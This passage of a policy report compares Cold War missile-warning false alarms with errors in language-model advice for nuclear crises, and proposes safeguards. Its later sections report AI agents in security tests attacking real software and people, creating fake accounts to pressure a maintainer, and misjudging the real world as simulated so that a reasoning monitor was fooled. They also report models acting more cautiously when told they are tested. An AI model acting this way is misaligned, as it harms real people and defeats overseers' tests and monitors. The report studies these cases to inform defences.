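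Leveson and colleagues make a similar complaint about both sides. They admire Sagan's collection of near misses but point out that readers can take it as evidence of luck or as evidence of a robust, well-defended system. They also doubt Perrow's chart, which places nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, even though no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and commercial flying is very safe. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have classified some systems partly by how often they failed, which would make the argument circular.

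In their critics' view, the high-reliability researchers made the same kind of mistake. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, with wide gaps between aircraft that leave time to correct an error. Its safety is therefore not evidence that good management makes a tightly coupled system safe.

Leveson and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the particular design, and that removing a hazard is usually cheaper and more effective than adding a backup. Some of NORAD's repairs, such as the new line checks and the separate test facility, answer Perrow's argument because they removed a route to failure instead of adding another safeguard.

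### What changed and what did not

There is good evidence that NORAD learned from specific faults. It dealt with each known route by which false data had reached other command posts, and officers rejected the false data every time. The fact that no interceptors took off in June 1980 is weaker evidence, because NORAD's own screens were clear that day.

NORAD, however, was more confident than its repairs justified. On 14 March 1980 its commander, General Hartinger, told the Air Force's chief of staff that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of the November incident. Test data had entered the warning system as real data twice in the previous ten days. In May, the faulty chip produced its first false warning. Hartinger could have correctly replied that the chip was a different problem, but a new kind of failure is also what Perrow would have predicted.

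The table compares GAO's 1981 report with its September 1985 testimony to Congress, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

| Subject | 1981 report | 1985 testimony |
|---|---|---|
| False warnings | New procedures and checks should prevent a repeat | NORAD had addressed the causes, but "the false events have not stopped" |
| Electrical power | NORAD had plans for a reliable supply | An uninterruptible supply was due that November |
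| New computers | Replacement due in 1988 | Modern equipment not ready before 1992 |
| Compatibility | NORAD should be free to choose computers that suited its work | NORAD and other commands still did not process data identically |

Congress had also recommended quarterly progress reports on modernising the system, and GAO found no evidence that anyone was submitting them.

The line about false events is less damning than it sounds, because GAO's summary does not give their number or say how serious they were, and Bruce Blair, the former missile launch officer, wrote that the failures after 1980 did not put forces on alert. High-reliability theorists would hope for a system that catches its errors early, even if it still makes them. The delays are harder to excuse, because GAO had been asking for better power and more suitable computers since 1978.

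Management was slow to change as well. Hart and Goldwater found that four Air Force commands shared responsibility for the warning system. SAC ran the sensors, a second command ran the communications, a third interpreted the data and a fourth developed new equipment. The senators saw no sign that this division had caused the June incidents, but they wanted one commander to manage the equipment and money. They also wanted the officers who judged whether an attack was under way to stay separate from those who would respond to it.

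GAO described similar confusion in the computer programme, which had eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. NORAD's commander had asked three times, without success, for the programme's managers to move to Colorado. By 1981 the Air Force had at least put that commander in charge of all of NORAD's computer purchases.

The investigators disagreed about one of the main lessons. Hart and Goldwater said federal purchasing rules made delays and obsolete equipment inevitable, and recommended exempting the warning system from those rules. GAO looked for a link between the rules and NORAD's problems and found none. The effects of a purchasing rule or a divided command are much easier to dispute than those of a broken chip, which leaves physical evidence that engineers can examine.

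Even less is known about the Soviet side. Podvig concludes that the record is not enough to tell whether Soviet institutions learned from their false alarms. Nobody kept a systematic account of them, and secrecy kept one part of the nuclear forces from learning what had happened in another. Learning may have been slow, because in March 1979, fourteen months after a radar unit's training data had caused a false alarm, the system again treated artificial data as a real missile.

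### Brown's trust in people

In the summer of 1980, Brown warned Carter more than once that another, unrelated malfunction might cause a false warning. But he reassured Carter that people would catch it. Because of these "human safeguards", he wrote, there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Hart and Goldwater also expected more false alerts, but thought that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980 because people had corrected the machines.

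Brown was right about the malfunctions and right that people had performed well, but "no chance" is far too strong. The officers succeeded under favourable conditions, with working sensors and no crisis between the two countries. Without the sensor data they would have been guessing, so the human safeguard depended on the equipment it was supposed to correct.

People also caused some of the errors, such as the test mishap of 6 March 1980 and the Soviet alarm of January 1978.

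Brown also saw a danger that after repeated false alarms someone might ignore a real one. The aim of dismissing false alarms conflicts with the aim of heeding real ones. Podvig thinks Soviet false alarms did so little harm partly because operators knew their equipment was unreliable and interpreted strange signals with that in mind. The same habit would have been dangerous in a real attack, and it would presumably have faded as the equipment improved.

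### Plans for a prompt launch

Blair's main criticism, according to the National Security Archive, was that safeguards grew weaker in the late 1970s, when launch under attack became an established part of American war planning. Until then, one safeguard had been confirmation that a Soviet attack was in progress or had already occurred.

A government that waits for nuclear explosions, as Soviet procedure normally required, will not retaliate because of a computer error. A government that plans to launch before the warheads land gives up that check and has less time to discover a fault in its warning system.

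Better equipment can make false warnings rarer while new war plans make each one more dangerous. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that engineers cut serious false warnings from one a year to one every five years, but new plans raise the chance of a mistaken launch after each warning from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch would double, from one in 100,000 to one in 50,000.

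Blair described a danger that would arise if a false warning lasted long enough to reach the President. His argument is sound within its limits, but the events of 1979 and 1980 do not demonstrate that danger, because none of those warnings lasted that long.

The argument now applies to Russia too. Podvig notes that Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies. In 2024 the government extended the provision to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. He suspects the wording is partly meant to keep opponents guessing and that the procedures may not have changed much. But he has no doubt a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

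### What near misses can prove

No false warning has ever led to a nuclear war. How much does that show? Suppose every alarm has the same chance p of leading to war, independently of the others. The chance that n alarms all end peacefully is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably consistent with a peaceful record, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, after 300 trials without an accident, they can say with 95% confidence that the chance of an accident is below 1% per trial. When n is small, 3/n is too high, and the exact solution is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

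| What counts as a trial | Trials without a war | 95% upper limit on the chance of war per trial |
|---|---|---|
| The alarms of November 1979, 3 and 6 June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995 | 5 | 45% |
| American missile display conferences, January 1979 to June 1980 | 3,850 | 0.08% |
| Years since the first known BMEWS false alarm, in October 1960 | 66 | 4.4% |

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. The five best-known alarms do not rule out a 45% chance that such an alarm causes a war, but they are also consistent with a chance of one in a million.

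The figure for display conferences looks far more reassuring only because officers held so many of them. At the 1979 rate of about 1,600 a year, a 0.08% chance of war at each one would mean more than one nuclear war a year. Eighteen months of peace is a short record, even with so many calls. The 66-year record is more informative, but it is still consistent with an annual risk of 4.4%, or more than one chance in three over a decade.

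The calculation also makes two doubtful assumptions here. It assumes that all alarms are equally dangerous, but none of the five came during a direct military confrontation. If an alarm is 1,000 times more dangerous in a crisis, a hundred that ended peacefully in calm years are very weak evidence of how one would end in another Cuban missile crisis. It also assumes that alarms are independent, but those of 3 and 6 June 1980 involved the same chip and many of the same officers, who had learned from the first.

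Counting unknown alarms that ended peacefully would increase n and lower the limit, so missing records are less troubling than a selection effect. If a false alarm had led to an all-out war, there might be nobody left to count it, so survivors would tend to find a peaceful record whether the risk had been large or small.

Analysts can still learn from near misses if they ask what stopped each one. In June 1980, the sensor readings would have exposed the error even if the warning had come during a crisis or shown more believable missile counts. It was luck that the counts contained random twos and that the week was calm. Sagan puts more weight on the luck, while Hart and Goldwater put more on the readings. Both were present, but only the readings are a reason to expect the next false warning to end well.

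With a count of dangerous chemical releases, analysts can begin to estimate how often one becomes a disaster. Perrow reports that after the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because other conditions, such as a large population nearby, were missing. Missile warning has no comparable count, partly because of the gaps in NORAD's records. In a chapter on the failure of nuclear deterrence for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Toton suggests testing mathematical models on the close calls of the Cuban crisis, but leaves open whether such models will be useful in practice.

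The record contains no case of the most important kind, in which a President or a General Secretary has minutes to judge a false attack. As of October 1980 no real warning had ever led to a missile attack conference, and no known Soviet false alarm led to a preliminary command. With zero trials, the rule of three gives no upper limit on the failure rate.

Drills and design studies have to fill that gap. According to Podvig, Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No period of peaceful service could confirm a probability that low. The estimate has to come from analysing the design, and that analysis can include only the failures somebody has thought of.

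## How errors in language-model advice differ from sensor false alarms

American and Soviet warning systems had the narrow task of reporting whether missiles were on their way. Officials can use a language model for much more, including summarising intelligence, assessing another government's intentions and proposing what to do. It can make some errors that no satellite or radar can expose.

### What military staffs use language models for

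In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial language models. It began with Google's Gemini and later added versions of ChatGPT and Grok so that users could get "a first, second and third opinion", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. In April DefenseScoop (2026) reported that staff had used the site to build 100,000 agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps. By late June they had built hundreds of thousands, and more than 1.6 million people had used the site, according to CDAO (2026), the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI.

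The documented uses are mostly office work. Joint Base San Antonio mentions writing documents, asking questions and doing research, and says the tool includes reminders to double-check its output. The Pentagon cleared its version of Gemini for sensitive but unclassified information, which rules out most intelligence about foreign missile forces. The Defense Standardization Program's *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026) says the risk of hallucination, in which a model invents content, is higher when the model relies only on public web data.

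Planning tools come closer to crisis advice. In March 2025 the Pentagon awarded Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, a prototype to support planning and decisions at the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific (DefenseScoop, 2025). Its language models would extract key details from masses of reports and help draft plans, and the system would handle classified information (Breaking Defense, 2025). An experimental Army program, COA-GPT, drafts possible courses of action. The goal is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

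*Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies into Common Operating Picture* (Pfaff and Hickey, 2025) explores using AI in the shared picture of a battlefield that commanders work from. Such a proposal is not evidence that a language model has advised officials in a real nuclear crisis.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will remain in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise doesn't cover the summary an official reads before deciding.

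### The two kinds of error compared

| Question | Missile warning | Language-model advice |
|---|---|---|
| Does a fact settle the matter within minutes? | Usually, if the sensors are working | Yes for a quotation or a number, no for an intention |
| What does the output contain? | A report of an event | A summary, a judgement or a recommendation |
| What does an error look like? | Random in June 1980, coherent in November 1979 | Usually coherent |
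| Can engineers find and repair the fault? | Often | Seldom in one place |
| Does the wording of a question matter? | No | Often |
| Can an adversary shape the inputs? | Yes, with difficulty | Yes, sometimes just by publishing something |
| Is there a known error rate? | Estimates, with gaps in the records | Measurable for facts, unknown for judgements |

In November 1979, sensor data showed in under six minutes that the reported raid was false. But sensors cannot detect intentions, so they could not show whether Brezhnev's complaint was propaganda or real alarm. Odom and Shulman disagreed about this, and the surviving records still do not settle it.

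*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* describes a thought experiment in which SAC's screen shows an assessment by a sophisticated AI system instead of the numbers. In 1980 SAC could telephone NORAD and ask whether there were any missiles. A call about the AI assessment might not help, because NORAD's staff might not know how the system had produced it.

Engineers traced the June 1980 fault to one device, and NORAD could switch to a different computer while they looked for the cause. A language model's answer depends on billions of numerical weights acting together, so there is rarely a single part to replace. The developer can retrain the model, but this may change other answers too. Users may not know that this has happened, because companies can change commercial models without notice, as *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026)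 warns.

Hart and Goldwater worried in 1980 that an enemy might feed stray data into the warning system to confuse its officers. That would have required access to the system or a convincing decoy. A government may be able to influence a language model's summary of its intentions just by giving a speech. Speeches have always been able to mislead human analysts too, but a language model can also mistake text hidden in a document for an instruction from its user.

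Estimates of warning systems' error rates were rough, but people could at least check them against a list of past alarms. Testers can similarly count a model's factual errors by comparing its summaries with the original reports. Advice on whether to threaten or negotiate has no agreed list of right answers to check it against.

### An invented memo

Suppose a language model has read several hundred reports about the fictional country of Norland and produces this summary for a national security adviser:

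> Norland has moved six mobile missile launchers out of their garrison since Monday and cancelled leave for officers in its missile forces. On Tuesday its foreign minister told parliament that Norland "will not wait to be struck". Norland is probably preparing to fire first within 48 hours. Bombers should disperse tonight.

The launchers have moved and the officers have lost their leave, but the minister's full sentence was "We will not wait to be struck before we ask for talks." Omitting "before we ask for talks" reverses its meaning.

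Anyone who opened the transcript would find the error in a minute. Last year's reports might also show that Norland moves its launchers and cancels leave every autumn for an exercise. Together, these discoveries would remove most of the reasons for expecting an attack, though they wouldn't prove that Norland is peaceful.

The checks that worked in 1979 and 1980 would not expose this error. Satellite photographs would confirm that the launchers had moved, which would make the memo more convincing. The radars would show no missiles, which would contradict a report of missiles in flight but not the memo's forecast. Nothing would contradict the forecast until the 48 hours were over. Even then, officials who had dispersed the bombers might conclude that the dispersal had deterred Norland.

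A language model's mistaken memo is more like the exercise data of November 1979 than the random twos that appeared in missile counts in June 1980, because all its parts fit together. A reader of fluent prose has no clue like a report that 220 missiles have already landed when there have been no explosions.

### Escalation in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight imaginary countries interacted for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, copies of a single model ran all eight countries and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended towards arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

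That experiment had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and teams simulated by three language models played through a crisis between the United States and China. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were not closer to the humans. The simulated teams also behaved much the same whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

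Single questions are easier to repeat than games. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, put 400 scenarios to seven models, varying the country in the leading role. When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia.

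The list of options also affected the advice. Once Gemini 1.5 Pro could recommend a threat of force, it usually did, so some of the apparent aggression came from the lack of a middle option.

Later models were still not reliably restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 nuclear crisis games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. They never chose any of the eight forms of concession or surrender, even when losing.

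GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and lost all four of those games against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

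The rules of the game explain part of this. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that made concessions was likely to lose. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the plots.

Models recommend nuclear use much less often when they answer a single question with milder options available. For their 2026 benchmark, Jensen and colleagues gave eight newer models 76 escalation scenarios. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. But the models recommended a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of answers. These results don't show whether models have become more or less aggressive since 2024, because the tests were so different.

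### The same question, different advice

A language model's advice can change when the same options are listed in a different order, whereas a radar that tracks the same object twice should give nearly the same reading. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, changing only the order of the options. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed just 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

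A user who asks only once does not see this variation. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. If ten officers each ask it once, there is an 89% chance that at least one will receive that recommendation, and nothing in the answer will show that most runs would have advised against it. In June 1980, by contrast, officers at different command posts could compare their screens by telephone.

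A model can answer consistently and still give bad advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer all five times on 72% of the escalation questions, more than any other model, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

The models' choices also depended on which country they advised. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias. In a sample of answers about China, a quarter cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

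Rewording a question can change a language model's advice even when the facts stay the same. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) let five models write their advice freely. They then set the randomness to zero and reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most of the models, the rewording changed the advice more than the randomness had.

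Changing the language can have an even larger effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent without risk of retaliation. The prompt presented this as an academic game and did not mention civilians or morality. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 30 runs for each combination.

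| Position of the country it advised | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. When Touchent asked in English about a country that was winning easily, the launch rate was 40%. It rose to 93% with an added instruction to write all the analysis in English, but was 37% when the instruction specified Japanese instead. Two allied staffs that work in different languages could therefore get opposite advice from the same model.

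The effect was not universal. Four of the other models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch in at least 83% of runs regardless of language or position.

### Can users correct it?

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think that calls to restrict such models are premature, because users can reduce escalation with simple measures. They repeated part of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral 7B. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Instructing the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57%.

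These effects are large for so little work, and they came from a model with little safety training. But the researchers tested only one model, with ten runs per setting. A lower temperature also makes answers more repeatable without making them more accurate.

The instruction to think about de-escalation may simply raise the model's threshold for recommending force, so that it misses more real threats. This would not show up in the game's results, because the game scored only escalation, not whether the countries achieved their other aims.

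### What a game can show about real advice

The experiments are most informative when researchers hold the facts constant and change one detail. If a model's advice changes with the language or from one run to the next, officials have reason to distrust a single answer from it, even if the test scenario was unrealistic.

Tests are much weaker evidence of how often a language model would give dangerous advice in a real crisis, partly because models behave differently when a prompt tells them they are being tested. Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model gave ratings for 32 scenarios, which combined factors such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3,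 and every model's score fell.

The sentence also changed which facts influenced the models most. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 when it was included. Telling a model the purpose of a test may therefore make it look more cautious than it would be in use. Presenting nuclear war as a board game in the prompt could have the opposite effect.

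Fixed lists of options are another limit, because a real adviser can suggest other options, such as consulting an ally or waiting for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Most of the alternatives they wrote were close to a listed option, often with conditions attached.

It is also unclear how much better people would do. Only Lamparth and colleagues included human players, and experts often disagree about a crisis. Nobody gave the 2026 questions to human experts, so their agreement can't be compared with the 43% figure. None of these experiments gave a model's advice to an official who then had to make a decision, so they don't show how much officials would trust it or be persuaded by it.

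### False alarms, missed attacks and deadlines

Like warning systems, language-model advisers can raise a false alarm, as the Norland memo does, or miss a real threat.

One of Payne's games contains a miss of this kind. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it threatened. On the last turn, Gemini cited that record and forecast an all-out conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. Gemini's forecast resembled the cry-wolf effect in people.

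A language model's summary can miss a threat by leaving out the one report that matters. This is harder to catch than a false quotation, because nothing in the text points to what is missing. NORAD's officers could find out within minutes whether a silent radar was working. To check a summary for omissions, someone has to read at least some of the original reports, so the summary saves less time.

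Sensors and language models can also both put people under time pressure. A missile's flight time sets a deadline that nobody can extend. The 48 hours in the Norland memo come only from the model's forecast, but they might hurry officials just as much. Faster planning tools could relieve some of that pressure if staff used the time saved for checking, or add to it if commanders expected decisions sooner.

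Time pressure may also change the advice itself. A radar's output doesn't depend on how much time its operators have, but GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. An official who tells a model that a decision is due in ten minutes may get a different recommendation from one who doesn't mention the deadline.

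## Separation, message checks and staged alerts applied to language-model advice

Four Cold War safeguards need no second source of evidence: keeping exercises apart from live operations, checking messages for changes, limiting what an unconfirmed warning can set off, and explaining alarming events to other governments. Each relied on some feature of the warning system or the people who ran it. Language-model advice has only some of these features, so only parts of each safeguard apply to it.

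### Exercise reports in live advice

NORAD's separate test facility was a good remedy for the accident of November 1979 because nothing connected it to the live computers. The false raid also had no effect on later missile counts once the test data stopped.

A language-model adviser may have neither feature. Exercise reports are ordinary text written to look real, and they can get into live advice months later, even if the exercise ran on its own computer.

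| Route | How an exercise report could get in | What would keep it out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared documents | Staff save an exercise briefing in a folder that the live model also reads | A separate document store for exercises |
| Stored memory | The model keeps notes between conversations and records a fictional event as a real one | A separate memory, which staff erase after the exercise |
| Search index | The program that finds documents for the model picks exercise reports because they resemble a real crisis | A separate index |
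| Training data | The developer trains the next version on staff conversations, including some from exercises | A ban on training with exercise material |

Material that enters a language model through its training data is the hardest to remove. Even after staff delete the original file, a developer cannot easily remove its influence from the trained model.

Suppose a military staff holds an exercise in March in which the leaders of Norland, the fictional country of the invented memo, move their launchers and secretly approve a first strike. In October, Norland's real launchers leave their garrison, and an official asks the live model what Norland did last time. If the March reports are in the index, the model may answer that Norland's leaders approved a strike, and accurately quote the minutes of a meeting that never happened.

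Labels help only if they stay attached to the text. Search programs often split long documents into passages, so a passage from page nine may not include the word "exercise" from page one. People miss labels too, as the warning officer in Hawaii did in 2018.

A rule equivalent to NORAD's test facility might read:

Exercises use a separate copy of the model, with its own documents, memory and search index. Every passage of exercise text carries a label, and a program rejects labelled text before it reaches the live model. Nobody trains the live model on exercise material.

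Staff could test the barrier by putting an invented detail, such as a nonexistent ship, into each exercise and later asking the live model about it. If the model describes the ship, exercise text has got through. A failure to describe it is weaker evidence that the barrier worked, because a different question might still bring the text up.

### When a model treats the real world as an exercise

The opposite mistake is also possible. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a computer security challenge. It had left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

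AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes unsanctioned action by agents in 10 of the 122 runs. One agent left public messages online that agents in later runs found and used. The institute had isolated the agents from its other computers, but material from one test still reached later tests through a public website.

The institute's researchers then replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

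Anthropic has reported four incidents of its own. In each, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. The setup error resembles one in March 1980, when a switch in the wrong position sent test data out as real. But in 1980 everyone involved knew about the test in advance and recognised the mistake at once.

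These models were following instructions to attack computers, not advising anyone, so the results are weak evidence of how often an adviser would mistake a crisis for an exercise. They do show that a government should not leave the model to work out whether it is in a crisis or an exercise. Nor should a government rely on a second program that reads the model's reasoning, because when Anthropic tested such a monitor on the most serious incident, that reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated.

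A clear statement from outside may help. Mythos 5 stood down in Anthropic's replays only when it received unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, and Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But it is safer to give the exercise copy no way to send anything out. Otherwise an agent practising a crisis might send an ultimatum to a real embassy.

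AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Exercises are also limited evidence of how a model would act in a real crisis, because models often suspect that they are being tested and may behave differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

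### What a message check can catch

NORAD's new message checks relied on its main computers having the correct missile counts before the faulty chip changed them. A check calculated from those correct counts could reveal any later change.

A language model's finished memo is also a message, and a program can check that it arrives unaltered. The cyclic redundancy checks that NORAD adopted would catch accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because anyone who alters the text can also calculate a new remainder. Detecting deliberate changes requires a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

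But a valid signature shows only that the official is reading what the model wrote. If the model itself made the mistake, which corresponds to an error in NORAD's main computer rather than in the chip, there was never a correct memo to compare with.

Checks against the source documents go further. The memo about Norland made several statements, and a program could check only some of them.

| Statement in the memo | Possible check | Result |
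|---|---|---|
| Six launchers have left their garrison | Compare the number with the source report | It matches, correctly |
| The minister said Norland "will not wait to be struck" | Search the transcript for those words | They match, but mislead |
| The same quotation | Display the minister's whole sentence | The reader sees that it continues "before we ask for talks" |
| Norland will probably fire first within 48 hours | None | There is no text to compare it with |
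| Bombers should disperse tonight | None | There is no text to compare it with |

The simplest quotation check would therefore miss the memo's worst error, because it detects only invented words and here the model left words out. Displaying the full sentence takes almost no extra work and would expose this error, though a misleading omission elsewhere in the transcript could still go undetected.

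These checks could also do harm, because an official who sees ticks beside the quotations may trust the unchecked forecast below them. The display should read "quotation matches source", never just "verified", and should mark every sentence without a source as the model's own judgement.

Three of NORAD's other repairs have useful equivalents:

- NORAD's staff got a display of what they were sending to other command posts. A government could likewise send each memo to the analysts whose reports it cites, at the same time as it reaches the official. The analyst who covers Norland could then telephone to say that the minister was offering talks.
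- NORAD's programs traced each message through every stage of its preparation. For a memo, the record would include the documents the model received, the exact question and the version of the model. Investigators could then try to reproduce an error, even if the developer had since changed the model.
- The new line checks had no space for missile counts, so a fault could not turn them into a warning. A daily summary could similarly have no section for military recommendations. This protection is weaker for a language model, because it can slip a recommendation into any paragraph.

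Sending the memo to the analysts is probably the most valuable of the three, because only this step shows the model's conclusion to someone who knows the subject. The analysts may be wrong too, and they may dislike a tool that competes with them, but they can at least notice when the memo has reversed the meaning of their own reports.

### Steps that an unconfirmed assessment may trigger

Before SAC changed its orders in June 1980, it alerted bomber crews even when it knew the data were ambiguous, as the Department of Defense told Carter. These alerts did limited damage because SAC had decided in advance which steps its officers could take, and those steps were reversible.

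This safeguard applies to language-model advice better than the first two do. It governs people and forces, so it works the same way whether a radar, a chip or a language model produced the warning.

But the list for language-model advice should be stricter than SAC's. SAC acted before confirmation because a submarine's missile might arrive within five minutes, and a forecast of another government's intentions seldom requires such a fast response. Models can also produce far more warnings. Suppose a staff's model writes 100 memos a day and one in 1,000 wrongly forecasts an attack. The staff would receive a false warning about every ten days, or 36 a year, and moving bombers each time would itself be dangerous.

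A government's list might look like this:

| Step | Could the other country see it? | Who may order it on an unconfirmed assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Call in analysts to read the source reports | No | The duty officer |
| Request new satellite photographs | Probably not | The duty officer |
| Recall bomber crews from leave | Possibly | The commander of the bomber force |
| Disperse bombers to other airfields | Yes | Nobody |
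| Threaten the other country | Yes | Nobody |
| Launch missiles | Yes | Nobody |

For actions listed under "nobody", even the head of government needs evidence from outside the model first. Dispersing bombers is reversible, but it is listed there because the other country's forces might react. The model would then read reports of that reaction and could cite them in its next memo as further signs of an attack.

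The drawback is that bombers would stay where they were if the model correctly warned of an attack but nothing else confirmed it. For a country with working satellites and radars, this is usually a reasonable risk, since those sensors would still detect the missiles. The risk is harder to accept for a country without such sensors.

The list should also state when each step ends. SAC's alert of 3 June 1980 continued for half an hour after officers had recognised the error. A mistaken forecast could keep forces on alert much longer, because evidence may never clearly refute it. Each step could lapse after six hours, for example, unless a named officer renewed it on the basis of new evidence rather than another memo based on the same reports.

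Finally, calling a meeting should not move any forces, as it did on 3 June, when the Pacific Command's aircraft took off. Officers may also hesitate to call a meeting if they know it will send aircraft up.

### Telling another government about an AI error

A prompt explanation to Moscow in November 1979 would have been useful because the American government knew what its forces had done and Soviet officers could have checked part of the account.

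Both conditions can hold for an AI error, provided that the notice describes what the forces did and not what the model got wrong. A government may never find out why a model misread a speech. It does know which bombers it has moved. If it had dispersed them because of the Norland memo, it could send this message:

> At 02.10 we began moving twelve bombers to other airfields because of a mistaken assessment. All of them will be back by 09.00. We have taken no other measures.

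Norland could check each of these statements with its own satellites and radars. The message would not reveal which model had failed or which sentence had caused the error, so an adversary could not use the message to cause the same error again.

A second event worth reporting is an AI agent entering another country's computers during a test. The victim might take the intrusion for the start of an attack, especially if it affected military networks. The 1971 agreement already requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other of interference with warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war. After the test of July 2026, AISI notified the website its agents had used and contacted other affected parties.

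Governments may also want to report a fault in a widely sold model, since several of them may use it. This is more delicate because a description of the fault could help an attacker. A private warning to the developer and other users, naming the version and the kind of mistake, would be safer than a public one.

No one can send notice of an error before discovering it. AISI's agents acted between 25 and 28 July before its security team noticed unusual traffic, and the institute then stopped all the runs within an hour. Anthropic took longer, finding an incident from January 2026 only in August because its first search had missed the relevant records. If a government took seven months to discover a mistaken assessment, it could still improve its procedures, but it would be too late to calm the crisis.

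### The Paris Call

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They committed themselves to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and called rapid alert systems for AI incidents essential (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

The details are much weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. There is no deadline, no list of reportable events and no central contact. By comparison, the agreements of 1971 and 1988 specify which events a government must report and how soon.

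The text also does not mention military advice. The signatories also want to share information about precursors of serious harm, and a mistaken memo that led a government to move its bombers might count as one, but a government that preferred to stay silent could easily argue that it does not.

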